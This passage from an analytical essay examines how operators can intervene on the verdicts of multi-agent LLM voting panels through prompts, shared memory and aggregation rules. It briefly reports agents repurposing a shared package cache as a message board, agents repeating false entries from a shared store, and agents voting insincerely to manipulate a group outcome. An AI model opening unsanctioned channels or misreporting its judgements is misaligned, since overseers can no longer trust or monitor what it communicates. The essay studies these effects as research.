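The relaxed definition keeps Woodward's switch condition, which requires the target to depend on the intervention alone. "Lean towards yes" fails this condition even with respect to the payment, because each case still depends on the request and the randomness in the agents' output. That makes it a soft intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues define a hard intervention as one that replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value. "Always vote yes" comes close to that if the agents obey.

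The prompt "Always vote yes" gives a tester extra control, but it produces five yes votes every time. Under the old prompt, only about one in 31 yes verdicts is unanimous. A tester who used the new prompt would find the right effect on payments but would see 0.5 stray calls per request, compared with 0.331 after an ordinary yes. The votes would also no longer depend on the request, so a functionalist who counts three yes votes as a decision because they arise in response to a request might doubt that the group was still deciding anything.

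A soft prompt can still support a causal estimate. Scheines's remedy for partial control here is to divide the change in the effect by the change in the verdict rate. For the executor's payment this gives 0.365/0.365 = 1, which is correct, since a yes verdict in place of a no adds exactly one payment. For stray calls it gives 0.1/0.365 ≈ 0.27, although the verdict causes none, because the division counts the prompt's entire effect as the verdict's. Softness is therefore less serious than the prompt's direct effect on stray calls. An engineer can eliminate that effect by removing the agents' own access to the payment service, which lowers the estimate for all calls from 1.27 to 1.

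Whether a prompt change is a soft intervention also depends on the target. In the example, the new prompt sets each agent's chance of voting yes at 0.6, whatever it was before, so it is a hard intervention on the agent's standing policy but a soft one on any single verdict. With real agents, the policy also depends on the underlying model, which its developer may update at any time.

### Verbal instructions in psychology

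Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that psychological interventions typically change several variables at once and do not fully determine the one they aim at. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, explain that experimenters cannot manipulate a thought or a feeling directly, so they rely on verbal instructions and other outside stimuli, which are rarely precise enough to change one state alone. For example, nobody can currently make a person feel a loss of control without also affecting motivation, attention or anxiety.

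The main case is ego depletion, the idea that self-control is a limited resource that people use up. In a typical experiment, participants resist eating cookies and then do worse on a difficult puzzle. Depleted self-control may be the reason, but resisting the cookies may also have left them annoyed or less motivated.

A system prompt is also a verbal instruction. "Lean towards yes" might make the agents more eager in general, so that each yes vote leads to a stray call with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. The expected number of stray calls would then be 5 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45, and a third of that would come from the added eagerness, which does not act through the votes. Eronen and Bringmann note that the kind of fat-handedness they describe is independent of the kind due to constitution, and both occur here. With a fixed counting rule, no wording could change the verdict without changing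 votes, but a more careful wording might not have made the agents more eager.

Operators have some advantages over psychologists. Eronen points out that researchers cannot reliably tell how fat-handed an intervention was, because they measure mental states indirectly, and that findings about a population do not support conclusions about one person. Operators have exact records of votes and tool calls, and they can run one agent on one request hundreds of times under each prompt. However, they can observe eagerness only through the behaviour it leads to.

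In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Eronen (2018) held that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. The 2020 version says only that nobody knows how far such interventions can support causal conclusions. The five-agent figures suggest that the problem comes from the combination, since the division above works for a soft prompt but fails when the prompt also has a side path.

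These problems do not affect experiments that test what an outside stimulus does, which Eronen and Bringmann explicitly exempt. A randomised comparison of the old and new prompts is such an experiment, so the problems arise only if the operator attributes the result to a change in the group's attitude.

### Telling members about the team

An operator could raise the verdict rate by stating a view to each member, such as "most refund requests are honest", or by telling the members about the team, for instance that four others are voting and that some of them are strict. Both prompts reach the members in the same way, as text that each agent reads separately. The definitions of an intervention concern causal routes rather than subject matter, so mentioning the group does not by itself make the second prompt more of an intervention on the group. The difference matters only if it changes how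 the members' votes correlate.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether wording can do this. Ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many of them there were. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten react alike, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they need to adjust in different ways. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

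- The plain prompt gave the rules and advised guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt added an invented character for each agent, with a job and a personality.
- The theory-of-mind prompt kept the characters and also asked agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

Coordination differed between the prompts, but success rates did not differ significantly. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. This measure was indistinguishable from zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents with characters also differed from one another more consistently, most of all under the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl concludes that prompt design can turn a mere aggregate into a "higher-order" collective.

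The evidence is more mixed for synergy, which here means information about what happens next that is available only from the agents' guesses taken together. A test on pairs of agents found significant synergy in 37 per cent of the plain groups and 44 per cent of the persona groups, but only 18 per cent of the theory-of-mind groups. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, the result for the theory-of-mind groups was significant against one baseline (*p* = 0.025) but not another (*p* = 0.991). Under the theory-of-mind prompt, adding a third agent to the most informative pair gave no extra information about the group's next error. Riedl interprets this as the agents aligning with the overall error rather than forming a more intricate structure.

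The theory-of-mind prompt is itself somewhat fat-handed. It mentions the other agents and also asks for step-by-step thinking, which the other two prompts do not ask for. A fourth prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking without mentioning the other agents would have separated the two influences. The plain prompt also contains some team language. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out that all of Riedl's agents knew that a group existed and had instructions to help it.

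Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. Compared with the persona prompt, the theory-of-mind prompt raised the success rate only for Llama 3.1 70B, from 59 to 61 per cent. It lowered the rate for the other three, including Qwen3, whose rate fell from 71 to 58 per cent.

No one seems to have independently replicated the synergy results yet. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) presents the original findings again without new data. In the closest independent work, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used the same game with other models and with groups of 2 to 17 players. In their smallest groups, they added instructions to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group's behaviour. This had no systematic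 effect on performance, and most models took more rounds to reach the target. They did not measure synergy, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts Riedl's main claim. Like Riedl's original study, theirs did not find that team wording reliably made groups more successful.

Maini and colleagues also found that agents running the same model behaved very similarly and sometimes made identical guesses. If the five voting agents always agreed, a shared prompt that raised each agent's chance of a yes from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the verdict rate by only 0.2, compared with 0.365 if they voted independently. Stray calls would still rise by 0.1, so the side path would account for a third of the extra calls.

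Telling agents about their partners can make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other guesses which. The first player can signal with a light for free, but the players have not agreed what the light means. The safe choice is to pay to remove a wall so that the partner can see the animal. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases, but in only about 5 per cent when the prompt also described its partner as an identical copy of itself. With that prompt, the model turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so the signal gave its partner no information.

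### The individualist's reading

An individualist can accept all these results and still say that the operator changed only the members. On this reading, "the group became more generous" is shorthand for five agents each voting yes more often. This is hard to fault for the original edit, because someone who tested each agent alone would find the new rate of 0.6 and, if the votes are independent, could calculate the verdict rate of 0.683 without running the group.

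But that calculation can fail badly. Suppose another prompt gives the agents a checklist that 68.3 per cent of requests satisfy and tells them to take turns using it. On each request, three agents vote according to the checklist and the other two vote no. The group's verdict is again yes on 68.3 per cent of requests. Yet each agent votes yes on only 0.6 × 0.683, or about 41 per cent of them, almost the same as under the old prompt. Measuring each agent's voting rate separately and assuming independence would give a predicted yes verdict on about 33 per cent of requests, less than half the true figure.

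The individualist can reply that the rotation is also a fact about how each agent votes on each request. That is correct, since the verdict supervenes on the votes and a full list of them settles it. No observation could refute the claim that nothing changed except the members and the relations between them. The stronger claim that studying the members separately is enough can be tested by measuring each agent alone, predicting the group's verdicts and comparing the predictions with what the group does. Such predictions may well fail when agents interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) builds on evidence that language models playing a simple coordination game can develop collective biases that the individual models lack, and finds that the number of agents strongly affects the outcome.

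A failed prediction would be evidence against the bolder individualist's view, but it would not show that the prompt was a clean intervention on the verdict, because the agents that take turns with the checklist still make stray calls.

### Checks before claiming a group-level effect

An operator who wants to credit an outcome to the group's attitude should first record each agent's tool calls, messages and other actions alongside its vote. Counting stray calls per yes vote as well as per request helps to identify their source. In the example, the new prompt raises stray calls from 0.2 to 0.3 per request but leaves them at 0.1 per yes vote, which suggests that the votes are the source of the increase. If the rate per yes vote also rises, the prompt has probably affected the agents in some other way. By a standard calculation, an operator needs about 370 requests under each prompt to have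 an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in stray calls per request.

Writing the same instruction in several ways is also useful. Hayler and colleagues renamed the two signals in their game from "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light, without changing the payoffs. The GPT models then removed the wall more often. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, became more likely to abandon the game, and translating the rules into German strengthened that tendency. An effect that appears with only one wording may have little to do with the view the operator meant to convey. If the prompt is about the team, one alternative should be equally long and demanding but not mention the team.

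The most informative comparison is between prompts that produce the same verdict rate through different patterns of votes. Besides the new prompt and the rotating checklist, the operator could have all five agents apply the checklist to every request, so that they always agree:

| Prompt | Each agent votes yes | Yes verdicts | Expected stray calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lean towards yes", independent votes | 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.3 |
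| Checklist, all five agents | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.341 |
| Checklist, three agents in rotation | 0.410 | 0.683 | 0.205 |

The executor pays equally often in all three cases, which supports treating the edit as a change in the group's verdict when studying payments. The stray calls differ, so a verdict rate of 0.683 has no single effect on them. This is the same ambiguity as in the cholesterol example, and *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* notes that it would remain even without confounding or random error. Collecting more data on one prompt therefore cannot remove it, but comparing prompts can reveal it. An operator would need about 420 requests per prompt to distinguish the rotating checklist from "lean towards yes", and about 3,000 to distinguish "lean towards yes" from the checklist that all five agents apply.

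## Changing a common memory

An operator can put a sentence such as "most refund requests are honest" into a common memory instead of the system prompt. Every agent receives the system prompt before it does anything, but a memory entry affects an agent only after that agent reads it. Agents can also write to a common memory, and programs outside the group can read it. Some designers build the whole system around such a memory. In a blackboard system, as *ARIADNE* (2026) defines it, agents interact through a shared, structured workspace instead of sending one another messages.

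The effect of editing an entry depends on the entry's role. Members may read it before they vote, the executor may act on it as the group's result, or members may use it to influence one another.

### An entry that members read before voting

Suppose the operator adds the sentence about refunds to the memory of the five voting agents, and an agent that has read it votes yes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. When the poll closes, three of the five have read it. The verdict is yes if all three readers vote yes, if two readers and at least one other agent do, or if one reader and both others do:

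P(*G* = yes) = 0.216 + 0.432 × 0.64 + 0.288 × 0.16 ≈ 0.539.

| Agents that have read the entry | Yes verdicts | Expected stray calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.539 | 0.26 |
| All five | 0.683 | 0.30 |

If all five agents read the entry, it has the same effect as the prompt "Lean towards yes". If only three agents read it, the entry is still a common cause of several votes and a soft intervention on the verdict, and has a side path through the agents' own calls to the payment service.

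The operator can aim the entry at particular members, which isn't possible with a shared prompt. Suppose only the fifth agent has access to the payment service, so that the expected number of stray calls is 0.04. If the three readers are among the other four agents, yes verdicts rise to 0.539 and stray calls stay at 0.04. If the fifth agent is one of the readers, yes verdicts rise by the same amount but stray calls rise to 0.06, so the edit has a side path only in this case.

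Agents often decide whether to consult a memory, which makes the effect of editing it harder to measure. If they look mainly when a request seems doubtful, agents that read the entry will vote differently from those that don't, for reasons unrelated to the entry. The operator can avoid this problem by choosing at random which requests come with the edited memory, then comparing all the agents' votes on the two sets of requests. When three of the five agents read the entry, the average agent's yes rate rises by 0.12. Dividing this by 0.6, the share of agents that read the entry, gives an effect of 0.2 for reading it.

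*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* shows how strongly the contents of a memory can affect the agents that read it. Four copies of one model each received a short arithmetic task and a store for named values. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. For example, one agent had to add the digits of 659838, another had to add the digits of 861298, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, so most results come in pairs, one from each version.

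In one condition, the researchers put both half-answers into the store before the agents started. This raised the number of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 solved the joint problem from 0 and 1 of 50 with an empty store to 48 and 50 of 50. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 runs of both versions, although its agents never wrote a half-answer to the store in 100 earlier runs of the original version. These agents needed a value and the store held the correct one, so an opinion about refunds would probably have a weaker effect. The researchers did not test whether agents would accept a wrong value.

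### A field that the executor obeys

Suppose the executor acts on a result stored in a field of the common memory. The votes cause the field's value, but the value does not supervene on them, because an operator can overwrite it without changing any vote.

Suppose the operator flips a coin for each request and, if it lands heads, sets the field to yes after the count. This meets all four conditions of the strict definition of an intervention on the field. The overwrite changes the field (i), and the field no longer depends on the votes (ii), provided that the counting program does not write to it again. The overwrite affects the payment only through the field (iii), and the coin is independent of the request and the votes (iv). The operator can also change the field while holding the votes fixed, which was impossible for the verdict, so Baumgartner's exclusion argument does not apply to the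 field.

When the field is overwritten, the executor always pays, and the expected number of stray calls stays at 0.2 if the members do not read the field. The prompt "Always vote yes" also leads to a payment every time, but it raises stray calls to 0.5. Overwriting the field thus shows that a stored yes does not affect stray calls, which the logs alone could not show.

But it is debatable whether the operator has changed the group's attitude or only forged a record of it. The case for forgery starts with the fact that the field can be wrong. If only two members voted yes, a stored yes is an error that anyone with the votes can point out. On List and Pettit's account, the group's attitude must be a function of the members' attitudes, and nothing the members believe or want determined the overwritten value. Similarly, Jørgensen and colleagues model an agent's utility as a function of other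 variables, not as a separate variable, because the relation is constitutive rather than causal. By the same reasoning, the verdict would be a function of the votes, and the field would be a separate variable.

Members may also reject an entry. In one run of the coordination experiment, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer replaced the first. The first agent, which had saved 52, found 77 there instead, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. This was a single episode, and the agent could check the sum, whereas an agent that reads about last week's vote usually has nothing to check it against.

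In some institutions, however, an entry in a record has authority of its own. In England, registration makes somebody the legal owner of land even if the entry was a mistake, although the mistake can be grounds for correcting the register. A designer could adopt a similar rule for the field and treat the votes as advice. A functionalist might add that a belief implanted by a hypnotist is still a belief if the person reasons and acts on it. Likewise, the members might read the field, treat the matter as settled and approve a customer's next refund because the last one went through. An observer would then predict the system's behaviour better from the field than from votes that the members no longer consult.

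*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a reader will rely on a common store. Six agents received information from invented sources over six rounds and proposed claims for the store. Another copy of the same model, the consumer, was then asked to answer a question using only the store. If the store contained one false claim and no competing true one, the consumer repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. If it also contained a true claim, the consumer gave only the false value in 15 per cent of 160 answers, and gave both values in another 46. The consumer never answered when no claim had entered the store.

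The consumer is more like the executor than like a member, because it had no other source and no vote of its own to remember. The benefit of a competing true claim is also less certain than it appears from the figures, because all those cases came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative confirmation arrived later.

An operator can find out how a system treats its field by overwriting the field so that it openly conflicts with the votes. If the members or the counting program restore the old value, the field was only a record. If the members accept the new value, the group may well come to hold the attitude that the field expresses. But that attitude depends on their acceptance, so the overwrite has changed it by changing the members, and only the relaxed definition covers such a change. Overwriting the field is a strict intervention on the group's attitude only if the entry counts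 as the group's decision whatever the members think. A designer can build the system so that the entry does count, but then it is less clear why one should call the decision the group's.

### A channel between members

Now suppose the five agents vote one after another, and each posts its vote in a memory field that shows only the latest vote. The first agent votes yes with probability 0.4. Each later agent reads the field and votes yes with probability 0.7 if it shows a yes and 0.2 if it shows a no. Every agent still votes yes on 40 per cent of requests, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. However, the votes now agree more often, which raises the rate of yes verdicts from 0.317 to 0.374.

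Suppose an operator changes the posted vote to yes but leaves the actual vote alone. The result depends on when this happens:

| Operator changes the posted vote | Yes verdicts | Expected stray calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.374 | 0.200 |
| After the first vote | 0.517 | 0.256 |
| After the second vote | 0.529 | 0.253 |
| After the third vote | 0.454 | 0.245 |
| After the fourth vote | 0.424 | 0.230 |
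| After the fifth vote | 0.374 | 0.200 |

An edit after the first vote causes the most stray calls, because it influences the most agents. An edit after the second vote produces slightly fewer yes votes but completes a majority more often. So an operator who reports only that "the entry was changed to yes" has left out the timing of the edit, which affects both outcomes.

The operator could also close the channel by giving each agent a private copy of the field. If an agent that finds no earlier vote votes yes with probability 0.4, the probability of a yes verdict falls from 0.374 to 0.317, while each agent's overall rate of yes votes and the expected number of stray calls stay the same. This is closer to a group-level change than any of the prompts above, since it alters only how the members' votes are correlated and would not show up in tests of each member separately.

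The coordination experiment included a similar comparison. In one condition each agent's store was private, but the prompt and the available operations were unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the joint problem in 49 and 47 of 50 runs in the two versions of the experiment when the store was shared, and in none when it was private. Its agents saved half-answers in all 50 runs under both conditions, so the failures did not come from a change in what they contributed. With a private store, the agents kept searching for the missing value and used the store more often, 6.2 times per agent instead of 5.0 in the original version and 8.5 times instead of 5.3 in the other. Another control condition, which removed the store altogether, was more fat-handed because it also removed a paragraph from the prompt and three of the four available operations.

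Timing also mattered, because the agents looked at the store on their first step, when it was still empty, and the partner's half-answer typically appeared one step later. When the prompt included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", 99 and 97 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents looked again after their partner had written. Without it, none did, and joint successes fell to 1 and 0 of 50 runs.

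Removing the clause was itself fat-handed with this model, because it changed both the writing and the second look. Without the clause, agents saved half-answers in only 28 and 23 of 50 runs. With GPT-5.4 mini, in the original version, removing the clause hardly changed how often agents wrote, but the number of runs in which one agent read another's entry fell from 33 to 11. The rebuilt version did not show this drop, though it lost many of this model's runs to malformed replies.

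Agents can use a shared memory as a channel even if nobody designed it for that. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI turned a shared package cache into a message board. Over many rounds, the content of a message may also outlast the entry that first carried it. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), groups of three agents kept no context between turns and had only messages and a shared text store that gradually decayed. Their behaviour stayed coherent for longer than entries lasted in the store, which the paper links to the agents' continual reading and rewriting. Deleting an entry late in such a process may therefore make no difference.

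Changing how agents interact does not always change the result. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) reports that memories of past cooperation changed which peers the agents consulted, with no detected gain in the accuracy of their answers. Such effects are hard to predict from a simple model of the group. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and are not naturally suited to analysing how agents adapt to one another.

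### Telling the roles apart

Three tests help identify what an entry does. Each should use a copy of the system so that the test doesn't affect real payments.

| Test | Members read it before voting | Executor obeys it | Members influence one another through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the entry after all members have read it but before the executor acts | Payment unchanged | No payment | This payment unchanged, but later votes may change |
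| Freeze the members' votes and edit the entry | Payment unchanged | Payment follows the entry | Payment unchanged |
| Replace the members and keep the entry | New members lean the same way as the old ones | Payment unchanged | New members continue the exchange, but lack whatever the old ones did not write down |

An entry is hard to erase completely because members that have read it may still have the text in their conversation history or have copied it elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, calls this an open problem, because a deletion has to reach every derived copy in every agent that read the original. Marking an entry as withdrawn is no substitute for erasing it. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), performance fell on three datasets when an agent marked redundant messages instead of removing them.

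*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates the effects of memory and conversation in a single model that talks to a user over several turns. The researchers give either a correct or an erroneous answer to the program that updates the memory, and independently give either answer to the program that generates the user's next question. Comparing the four combinations shows how much of the error's effect comes through each route. In a group, an operator could similarly erase an entry from the common memory, from the members' histories, from both or from neither.

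For the second test, the operator has to replay the votes that members have already cast, because members would still respond to the edited entry even if their parameters and prompts stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran a looser version of this test by preventing the six agents from reading the store while the consumer continued to read it. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims the agents proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, but the share of false answers from the consumer fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. With Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, the share of false answers fell from 0.30 to 0.25. These are differences of two or three answers in 60. The store clearly worked as a channel between the Claude agents, but closing it hardly affected the consumer's answers because the false claims came mainly from the agents' outside sources. The store in this comparison admitted every claim. The channel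 might have mattered more if several agents had been required to agree first, but the experiment did not test this.

Giving each member a private copy of the memory distinguishes an entry that members merely read from one through which they influence one another. Freezing the votes does not. With private copies, members can still read what the operator wrote, but they can no longer read what the others write.

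The third test is whether an attitude persists without the members that formed it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent another agent's memory and conversation history but left its persona unchanged. The agent then behaved much more like the one whose memory it had received. The memories were private, and the conversation history moved with them, so the result does not show that an entry in a common memory would be enough. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. All six models tested lost knowledge when a successor had only its predecessor's note, although a note written by an agent that could read the full record recovered most of the loss.

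Even if the new members behave like the old ones, the entry may not be the cause, because fresh copies of the same model will often vote alike on the same request whatever the memory contains. The operator should therefore also replace the members and leave the memory blank, and attribute only the difference between the two results to the entry.

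## Changing the aggregation rule

Changing the aggregation rule can change the verdict of the five voting agents while every vote stays the same, whereas editing a prompt or a memory entry can do so only by changing an agent's vote. The rule therefore seems to be the ideal place to intervene on a group attitude, since the operator can leave the members unchanged. But unlike the other edits, a new rule raises the doubt that the operator may have changed only how the votes are counted, not the group's attitude.

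### Lowering the threshold

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold from three yes votes to two, and each agent still votes yes with probability 0.4. The verdict is now yes unless at most one agent votes yes:

P(*G* = yes) = 1 − 0.0778 − 0.2592 ≈ 0.663.

The rate of yes verdicts rises from 0.317 to 0.663, close to the 0.683 observed with the prompt "Lean towards yes". Stray calls stay at 0.2 per request because the agents vote as they did before. The whole increase comes from requests with exactly two yes votes, which make up 34.6 per cent of all requests.

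If the aggregation rule is part of the verdict's base, changing it has no side path to anything in the example. Scheines's method, which divides the change in the effect by the change in the verdict rate, gives the correct answer for stray calls, 0/0.346 = 0. The same method gave 0.27 when the intervention was on the prompt.

Sorting the logs by verdict exposed the prompt's side path, but it is misleading here. The agents behave exactly as before, and the overall rate of stray calls stays at 0.2 per request. Yet the rate falls from 0.331 to 0.263 after a yes verdict and from 0.139 to 0.077 after a no. Both rates fall because requests with two yes votes have moved from the no group, where they had the most stray calls, to the yes group, where they have the fewest.

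Lowering the threshold is a soft intervention on the verdict, because the verdict on a single request still depends on the votes. A threshold of zero would fix the verdict at yes and, like overwriting the stored result, would leave stray calls at 0.2. But the panel would no longer be deciding anything, because its verdict would be yes whatever its members thought. The operator would fully control the verdict but lose the attitude under study.

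### Voting on the premises instead of the conclusion

Changing the rule can also reverse the group's judgement while the threshold stays at a simple majority. Suppose three agents handle refunds, and all accept that the company should pay a claim if and only if it is genuine (*p*) and the warranty covers it (*q*).

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
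| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*", a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The group refuses the refund by two votes to one if the agents vote on the conclusion, but grants it if they vote on the premises and the group draws the conclusion that follows.

The trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out a result that List and Pettit proved in 2002. When the propositions are logically connected, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

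- it works for every combination of consistent and complete judgements that the members might have;
- the group's own judgements are always consistent and complete;
- all members have equal weight;
- the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The table shows why. Two of the three agents accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both". A rule that treats all agents alike and all propositions alike must accept or reject all three propositions, and either result is a contradiction.

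List and Pettit give up the last condition, so the group's votes on the premises can settle the conclusion, or its vote on the conclusion can settle the premises. The group can then hold a view that none of its members holds. If there is a third premise and each agent rejects a different one of the three, every premise still wins by two votes to one. When the premises settle the conclusion, the group therefore accepts a conclusion that all three agents reject.

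Other solutions also have drawbacks. Requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* on *k* propositions guarantees consistency, but for three agents and three propositions this requires unanimity, and the group would often reach no judgement. One could also choose the consistent set of judgements that differs least from the members' own. For the refund agents this produces a three-way tie, because each agent's set differs from the other two agents' sets on four judgements in total.

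Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion usually lead to the same verdict. If each agent independently accepts each premise with probability 0.6, the group pays 29.5 per cent of claims when it votes on the conclusion and 42.0 per cent when it votes on the premises. Switching from the conclusion to the premises reverses about one verdict in eight, always from no to yes, because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts both premises.

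The operator can make this switch without affecting the members only if the members have already judged all three propositions. If they have voted only on the conclusion, the operator must ask them new questions to apply the premise rule, which changes their prompts. An agent that judges the premises one at a time may well reach a different view of the conclusion.

### What the new rule changed

On the simplest reading, the rule is part of the base, which has to include any threshold that somebody might change. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold from three to two after the poll has closed with two yes votes. The operator then changes the group attitude through a part of the system that isn't a member. Under the relaxed definition, this is an intervention on the verdict with respect to the payment. This reading assumes, though, that a single attitude changed from no to yes.

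A sceptic will compare the change to a university lowering its pass mark from 60 to 50. A student with 55 now passes but knows no more than before. For the panel, let *G*₃ mean "at least three yes votes" and *G*₂ mean "at least two yes votes". Both variables have a value on every request, whatever the rule. The change leaves P(*G*₃ = yes) at 0.317 and P(*G*₂ = yes) at 0.663. On this reading, the operator changed only which variable the executor acts on and people call the verdict.

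The difference is substantive because the two variables carry different information. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, illustrate their model with five agents that each approve a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.25. If the agents err independently, the committee approves 94.2 per cent of good proposals and 10.4 per cent of bad ones with a threshold of three, and 99.3 and 36.7 per cent with a threshold of two. A yes verdict is about nine times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one with a threshold of three (the old rule), but less than three times as likely with a threshold of two (the new rule). Someone who took a yes to mean that the panel trusted the claim should no longer do so after the change.

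The operator can test whether an edit changed only the rule by applying both rules to the stored votes from before and after the edit. If only the rule changed, each rule gives the same rate of yes verdicts in both periods. The new prompt fails this test because it raises the rate under either threshold.

The pass-mark comparison works better for beliefs than for decisions. Passing an exam is a status with consequences, and the student with 55 really has it. A functionalist will likewise say that the panel decided to pay under the new rule and would not have under the old one.

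One can also read the edit as a soft intervention on the group's standing policy rather than on any single verdict. The lower threshold reverses the verdict for 10 of the 32 vote patterns, whatever the agents are voting on. If the panel also decides whether to close customers' accounts, it will now close more of them.

Rewording the question distinguishes lowering the threshold from changing one attitude. Suppose the agents vote on whether to *refuse* the payment, and each votes to refuse with probability 0.6. With a threshold of three, the panel pays on 31.7 per cent of requests, as before. Lowering the threshold to two cuts that to 8.7 per cent. The same edit therefore doubles payments when the agents vote on whether to pay, but cuts them by almost three quarters when they vote on whether to refuse. A prompt that made the agents more willing to pay should raise payments with either wording.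 Lowering the threshold thus makes the group more likely to adopt whatever proposal is on the ballot, rather than more generous.

This policy reading seems the most accurate for a rule that stays in force. An operator could narrow the policy by applying the lower threshold only to refunds, but it would still cover every refund rather than one. The base reading is adequate for a request whose votes have already been cast, and it gives the same predictions about payments as the policy reading. The pass-mark reading matters to anyone who compares the group's attitudes before and after the change, because "verdict" refers to a different thing in each case.

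### Whether the rule makes group attitudes irreducible

Two groups whose members have identical attitudes can form different group attitudes if their aggregation rules differ. List and Pettit conclude from the discursive dilemma that we cannot explain what such groups do by their members' attitudes alone, and have to treat the groups as agents in their own right.

An individualist can answer that List and Pettit themselves let the members' whole sets of judgements determine the group's, so anyone who knows the refund agents' judgements and the rule can work out what the group will do. Kurt Sylvan's *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) defends a position of this kind, in which group agents are real but redundant in explanations. Moen goes further and would eliminate group agents from social explanations.

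The dispute depends partly on how one reads a rule change. List and Pettit need the two groups to differ in attitude. The groups don't differ in attitude on the pass-mark reading, because every way of counting gives the same result for both, and they differ only in which count they act on. They do differ in attitude on the base reading, but the difference lies in a line of code that an individualist can include in a description of how the group works. So a rule change does not show that the verdict has effects beyond those of the members and the rule together.

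The aggregation rule may also determine whether it helps to treat a group as an agent, as the contrast between VCG and random-dictator countries in the pollution simulation suggested.

### Members who know the rule

Members who know the rule may vote differently when it changes, and Moen's case against group agents rests on this. Suppose agents B and C care only about the conclusion, which both reject. Under the premise rule, sincere voting would lead to a refund. B can prevent it by voting against *p*, which B accepts, and C can prevent it by voting against *q*. If they instead care about the premises and want the group to accept both, they will vote for the refund under the conclusion rule, although each thinks it is wrong.

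| Agents B and C | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Vote sincerely | Refuse | Pay |
| Vote for the conclusion they want | Refuse | Refuse |
| Vote for the premises they want | Pay | Pay |

When members vote strategically, changing the rule does not change the result, which depends on what the members care about. Moen infers that members, rather than rules, control a group's attitudes. Members can even give the group a belief they all think is false. In Moen's example, all three members of a party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two vote against that proposition to stop the party from supporting emission cuts.

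By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule except dictatorship can give some voter a reason to misreport if there are at least three possible outcomes. List and Pettit suggest discouraging this by encouraging a culture in which members approve of one another's sincerity. Moen replies that members would have to know one another's real views, and that they are unlikely to disapprove of a lie that gets most of them what they want.

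A single yes-or-no vote leaves less room for strategy, since an agent that wants the payment can never prevent it by voting yes. But the five agents might still respond to a lower threshold by becoming more careful. If each then voted yes with probability 0.226 instead of 0.4, the rate of yes verdicts would return to 0.317, and stray calls would fall from 0.2 to 0.113. The rule change would then affect stray calls through the votes, the same kind of side path that made the prompt edit fat-handed. The operator can prevent this by recording the votes first and then choosing the threshold with a coin flip, so that no vote can depend on which threshold applies.

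It is unclear how often language models vote strategically. The benchmark *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) computes the result of every ballot a model could cast and checks whether a false ballot would serve the model's assigned preferences better than a sincere one. This distinguishes a model that votes sincerely even when lying would help it from one that tries to manipulate the vote and miscalculates.

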